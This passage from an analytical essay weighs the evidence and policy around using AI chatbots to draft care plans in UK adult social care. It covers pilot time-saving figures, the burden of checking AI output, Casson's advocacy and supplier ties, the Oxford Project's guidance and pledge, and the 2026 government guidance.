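The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers assume full responsibility for transcription tools, though their views of the tools' reliability vary widely. This seems to be the arrangement that the care workers wanted to avoid. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) adds that social workers take on this responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance.

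A written policy may not protect a care worker. An employer may require staff to check every plan against the notes but give them five minutes for a check that takes twenty. A worker who runs out of time has not followed the procedure, so under the 2024 statement she could not expect her employer to take full responsibility for any resulting harm.

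## Less paperwork, better care and the safeguards Casson asks for

A twenty-minute check uses up some of the time that a chatbot saves, and saving time is the main reason to use one. In its September 2026 guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care suggests that AI care-planning software may reduce administration, which can give staff more time for care and so lead to better outcomes. The department is right to say only "may" and "can", because this depends on the software still saving time after somebody has checked its work, on staff spending that time with residents, and on residents being better off for it.

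### Time saved on paperwork

The most impressive figures come from a pilot of an AI tool by social workers at Swindon Borough Council. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the average time to write up a Care Act assessment, in which a council works out what support an adult needs, fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The tool was particularly useful to staff with visual impairments and those whose first language was not English. The department also reports a 63% cut in administrative time, but this may be the same result reported twice, since writing-up time also fell by about 63%.

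The department does not say how many social workers took part or whether the hour and a half includes checking. An assessment also differs from a care home's plan, which staff build up over months and update whenever something changes.

In Peterborough, council staff built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved around 15 minutes each time, or about 300 hours. Staff ask it for advice but do not use it to write care plans. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for time saved writing care plans in a care home or homecare agency.

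AI also creates work. The care leaders in the survey Lepone reported now have to check AI-generated information for accuracy, completeness, and bias or discrimination. Suppose a manager takes two hours to write a new resident's plan by hand. If she needs 20 minutes to enter the notes in a chatbot and 40 to check its draft, she saves an hour. A month later, only the resident's medicines have changed. She could amend the plan herself in ten minutes, but if the chatbot rewrites the whole plan, she has to spend another 40 minutes checking it.

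The most attractive benefit Green has suggested is that AI could "allow people to revisit care plans more often", as she told The Guardian in 2024. Plans go out of date, and a resident who comes back from hospital unable to stand needs a new one that day. Green said she would not encourage anyone to use AI this way yet, but that organisations were developing apps and websites to do this. Such a tool would probably save more time if it proposed one change at a time and showed the daily note that prompted it, because staff would have much less to check.

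IMPACT, a UK centre that helps the social care sector put evidence into practice, published *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* in 2026. The report, which draws on a short review by Kate Hamblin and Blue Maigenien, notes concerns that much of the evidence for AI's benefits is small-scale and linked to technology developers, who have an interest in the result. The British Association of Social Workers has called for more evaluation.

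ADASS's *Why social care professionals are leading the way in purposeful AI adoption* is a good example of the problem. ADASS represents directors of adult social services, but the research came from its partner System C, a software supplier that also endorsed the Oxford Statement. System C surveyed nearly 300 health and social care professionals and found that 97% of those in social care agreed that AI "built to solve real-world challenges" would help them. That statement is hard to disagree with, and agreeing with it doesn't show whether any particular product saves time.

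### Where the saved time goes

In Swindon, the average assessment conversation also fell from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. The department counts this as a benefit, but it means social workers spend less time with the people who need help. Much of the longer conversation may have gone on note-taking, and people may have been glad to finish sooner. Some may also not have got round to mentioning what worried them most. The department does not report what they thought of the change.

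Social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research thought that AI tools had improved both their relationships with the people they supported and their work-life balance, according to Information for Practice. If their work-life balance did improve, they kept part of the saved time for themselves. Care workers who do unpaid paperwork after a shift would have every right to do the same, and a rested worker may well give better care.

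If paperwork takes less time, an employer could also put fewer people on the rota. IMPACT lists increased loneliness as a risk if organisations introduce technology mainly to save money. A home that wants residents to benefit would have to protect the time saved, for instance by keeping staffing the same and recording how staff use it. None of the published pilots appears to have done this for care plans.

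Even if staff do spend more time with residents, the care plans may get worse. To write a plan, a worker has to think about what a resident needs, and often has to go back and ask. Some of IMPACT's local networks, which brought together carers, staff and people who receive care, feared that AI would weaken human skills. The network at Abbotsford Care in Scotland decided that staff should see themselves as editors and curators instead of creators. That sounds sensible, but a new worker who has never written a plan may not know what a good one should contain.

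The September guidance says there is limited evidence that generative AI can create "truly personalised care plans". Thorn, Casson's fellow coordinator, is even more cautious in *Into Perspective*, suggesting that AI could help summarise documents and draft standard communications but reporting "serious concerns" about using it to develop care plans or decide what people need. A cautious care provider could use AI to save time on letters while its staff continue to write the care plans.

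### The roundtable and the article for The Access Group

In November 2025 Casson hosted a roundtable in London for about 30 residential care providers and specialists. Access Health, Support and Care convened it and is part of The Access Group, which sells software to care providers and had endorsed the Oxford Statement. Social Care Today's *What we can all learn from care sector roundtable on AI* relies on details from the organisers, so its account is friendly.

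Participants discussed how to manage the risks when care workers use consumer tools such as ChatGPT for care planning "without proper safeguards". The article does not attribute this concern to Casson or explain what the participants decided. Casson spoke more generally, saying that care providers were already grappling with AI and that "the challenge isn't whether to engage with AI but how". He wanted them to use it in a way that improved care, protected vulnerable people and maintained trust.

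That is realistic as a description of the whole sector, since staff already use these tools and a ban may only lead them to hide it. It is less helpful to a manager considering a particular task, because she still has to decide whether to allow AI for it. She can let staff use it to plan a quiz but not to write a resident's care plan.

Hallmark Luxury Care Homes has made some of these choices, according to Nye Brown, who runs it. The company has a policy on how care workers may use AI, and it has chatbots that help staff find company policies. A worker can ask one of these chatbots how to report a fall without giving it any information about a resident.

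Thorn called for training in how to question AI's output and wanted the sector to share examples of AI failing. Sharing failures would help to correct the evidence that IMPACT criticises, because a supplier has little reason to publicise a bad trial. But a care home also has reason to keep quiet, because families and inspectors may read about its mistake. Social Care Today does not report how Thorn would overcome that.

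Some training has followed. techUK's *AI in social care* advertised a free day for care providers on 16 November 2026. The technology trade body arranged it with the Digital Care Hub, the National Care Forum and the Oxford Project's successor. The programme included AI-assisted care planning, data protection impact assessments and a care provider's "honest account" of adopting AI. One day for leaders and their teams is a start, but it will not reach most night staff.

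Six months after the roundtable, Casson set out his views more fully in *From Promise to Practice* (2026), an article on The Access Group's own website. He argues that organisations should settle their values and purpose before they choose tools. He proposes that they ask what problem they want to solve, who benefits, what risks they introduce and how they will support professional judgement instead of overriding it.

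He calls his approach "augmentation, not automation". He wants AI to help staff plan, set priorities and find relevant information, and to reduce repetitive administration, while people continue to make the professional decisions. He warns that poor use can distort practice and erode trust. However, the phrase offers little protection. Stephen Kenealy, whose company sells AI telephone systems, used the same words in a contribution printed alongside Thorn's. If a chatbot drafts a whole care plan and a tired worker approves it, that could count as augmentation because a person makes the final decision, even though in practice the chatbot has made most of the decisions.

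Casson's best answer to that is "healthy scepticism". He found it among the senior leaders of one organisation his firm met, and he thinks organisations need to train this scepticism so that it guides how they introduce technology and does not become a reason to avoid it. In a care home, that could mean asking a supplier to show how often its product leaves out a swallowing risk, and refusing to buy until the supplier does. Casson does not go into this detail. The article does not mention ChatGPT or any other chatbot, and has no figures on time saved or quality of care.

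Casson gives a good deal of praise to the host, The Access Group. He argues that care providers suffer from having too many separate systems, which duplicate data and make staff switch between screens. He recommends integrated platforms and describes the company as "well suited" to providing one. He writes that it does not claim perfection but is showing "a direction of travel which is responsible".

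Casson discloses his firm's work with The Access Group, and his biography on the page names the roundtable series he organises with it. He doesn't say what, if anything, the company pays him. His complaint about fragmented systems may be fair, and many care managers would recognise it. But a company that sells an integrated platform benefits when a respected adviser tells its customers they need one, so his own question about who benefits applies to his article too.

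His GOLTC profile also lists *The human-AI partnership in dementia care*, due in the Journal of Dementia Care in November 2025. The word "partnership" suggests he was already thinking along similar lines.

### The Oxford Project's definition, demands and pledge

Casson and his co-authors are more specific about values in the Oxford Project's white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI. They define responsible use as use that supports the basic values of care and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach" them. Those values include dignity, wellbeing and equality, as well as people's human rights, their independence, and their choice and control.

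This test is demanding because avoiding harm is not enough to pass it. A worker could check a chatbot's plan perfectly and still fail if nobody had asked the resident what he wanted, since the home would have taken away some of his choice and control. The word "unfairly" is harder to apply. It presumably allows for conflicts between values, such as when a sensor reduces a woman's privacy but lets her keep living alone.

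The project turned the definition into guidance written as "I" and "we" statements. Residents and care workers can use the "I" statements to judge how an organisation treats them, while care providers and technology companies check their own conduct against the "we" statements. According to Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI*, the statements describe what good use would look like and may not reflect people's current experience. The project launched the guidance at a summit of more than 150 people in Oxford in March 2025.

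The summit also exposed a disagreement about personal data. Rivers (2025), in *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025*, reports that Hamblin thought bias and opacity in how AI uses data made it hard for people to give meaningful consent. John Boyle, a consultant and one of the white paper's co-authors, argued that personalised care needs more personal data and that "the risks are worth it for the benefits". A shared definition had evidently not settled how much of a resident's personal data a care home may give to an AI system. Casson helped to close the event, but Rivers does not record his view on this.

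At the same event the project issued a call to action with six demands. The most important for care plans is for UK governments and regulators to create proper rules and ways of holding people to account. In the white paper, Casson and his co-authors ask for "clear and enforceable guidelines" and for governments to designate a body to close the gaps in regulation. The Department of Health and Social Care had promised national standards for care technology, and they want these to respect human rights law, equality law and the duty to promote wellbeing in the Care Act 2014. They worry that organisations adopt AI because the care system is under pressure, and that this may distract them from people's rights.

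The third product of the summit was a pledge for technology suppliers, whose working group Casson chairs. The Digital Care Hub's 2026 slides, *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care*, list its seven headings: ethical innovation, responsible use of data, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, continuous learning and collaboration, accountability, and responsible development. Under the heading on data, suppliers also promise to train users and manage risks and incidents.

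A care manager could use the pledge as a list of questions for a salesperson. It is much weaker as a safeguard, because signing is voluntary and neither Care Talk nor the slides mention any inspection or penalty. It also does not bind companies that have not signed, so it offers little protection to a resident whose care worker uses a chatbot on her own phone.

The project has since become an alliance that shares good practice. According to the University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026), the alliance is producing recommendations on governance for technology companies and care providers.

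### What the government asks for

In the white paper they finished in April 2025, Casson and his co-authors complained that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) and other care regulators had published no clear guidance on AI. That has partly changed. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, encourages AI where it benefits people and makes services more effective and efficient, and offers principles for using it well.

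In its September guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care requires a member of staff to review any care plan that AI has helped to write and make sure it is accurate, and tells organisations not to breach data protection law. The department includes chatbots among the tools already in use in direct care. Its advice on care planning does not mention bias or completeness, but the care leaders in Lepone's report were already checking for both.

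When describing sensors that monitor residents, the department claims that an AI system can "think independently", much like a human. A care worker who believes this may be slower to question a draft plan.

The department links to the Oxford Project's guidance in its opening summary. On 23 October 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed this, announcing that the project's outputs "are part of the official government guidance for social care". That is a little overstated, since the department recommends the project's work but doesn't require providers to follow it. Still, the department now directs every care provider in England to guidance that Casson helped to organise, which is probably his most practical achievement in this field.

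The second document appeared four weeks later, so the institute's announcement cannot refer to it. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care, covers services for children and adults in England. It is mainly for local authorities, although the departments say its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care. It comes with a quick guide for practitioners, and the departments expect to add more resources.

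The Department of Health and Social Care summarises its principles as governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. Care workers in Oxford had asked their employers for something similar in 2024. The announcement does not mention bias, general-purpose chatbots or the Oxford Project.

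The joint guidance is non-statutory, whereas the project had called for enforceable rules. *Clear the fog*, from the health think tank the Nuffield Trust, also asks for clear and consistent advice on how care providers can and should use AI tools. It suggests national guidance or a register of suppliers, which would help small care providers that have nobody to assess a product.

Care leaders in the survey that Lepone reported on 5 October 2026 named confusion over governance requirements as the greatest obstacle to adopting AI successfully. The September guidance had come out less than a week earlier, almost certainly after they answered, so their answers do not show that it failed. Many had written their own policies, and they did not feel well enough supported by regulators and the councils that buy care. In its report on the research, Care England asks for more money for training and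 for regulators and councils to work more collaboratively. It also wants the Casey Commission, the independent inquiry into the future of adult social care in England, to consider the role of AI.
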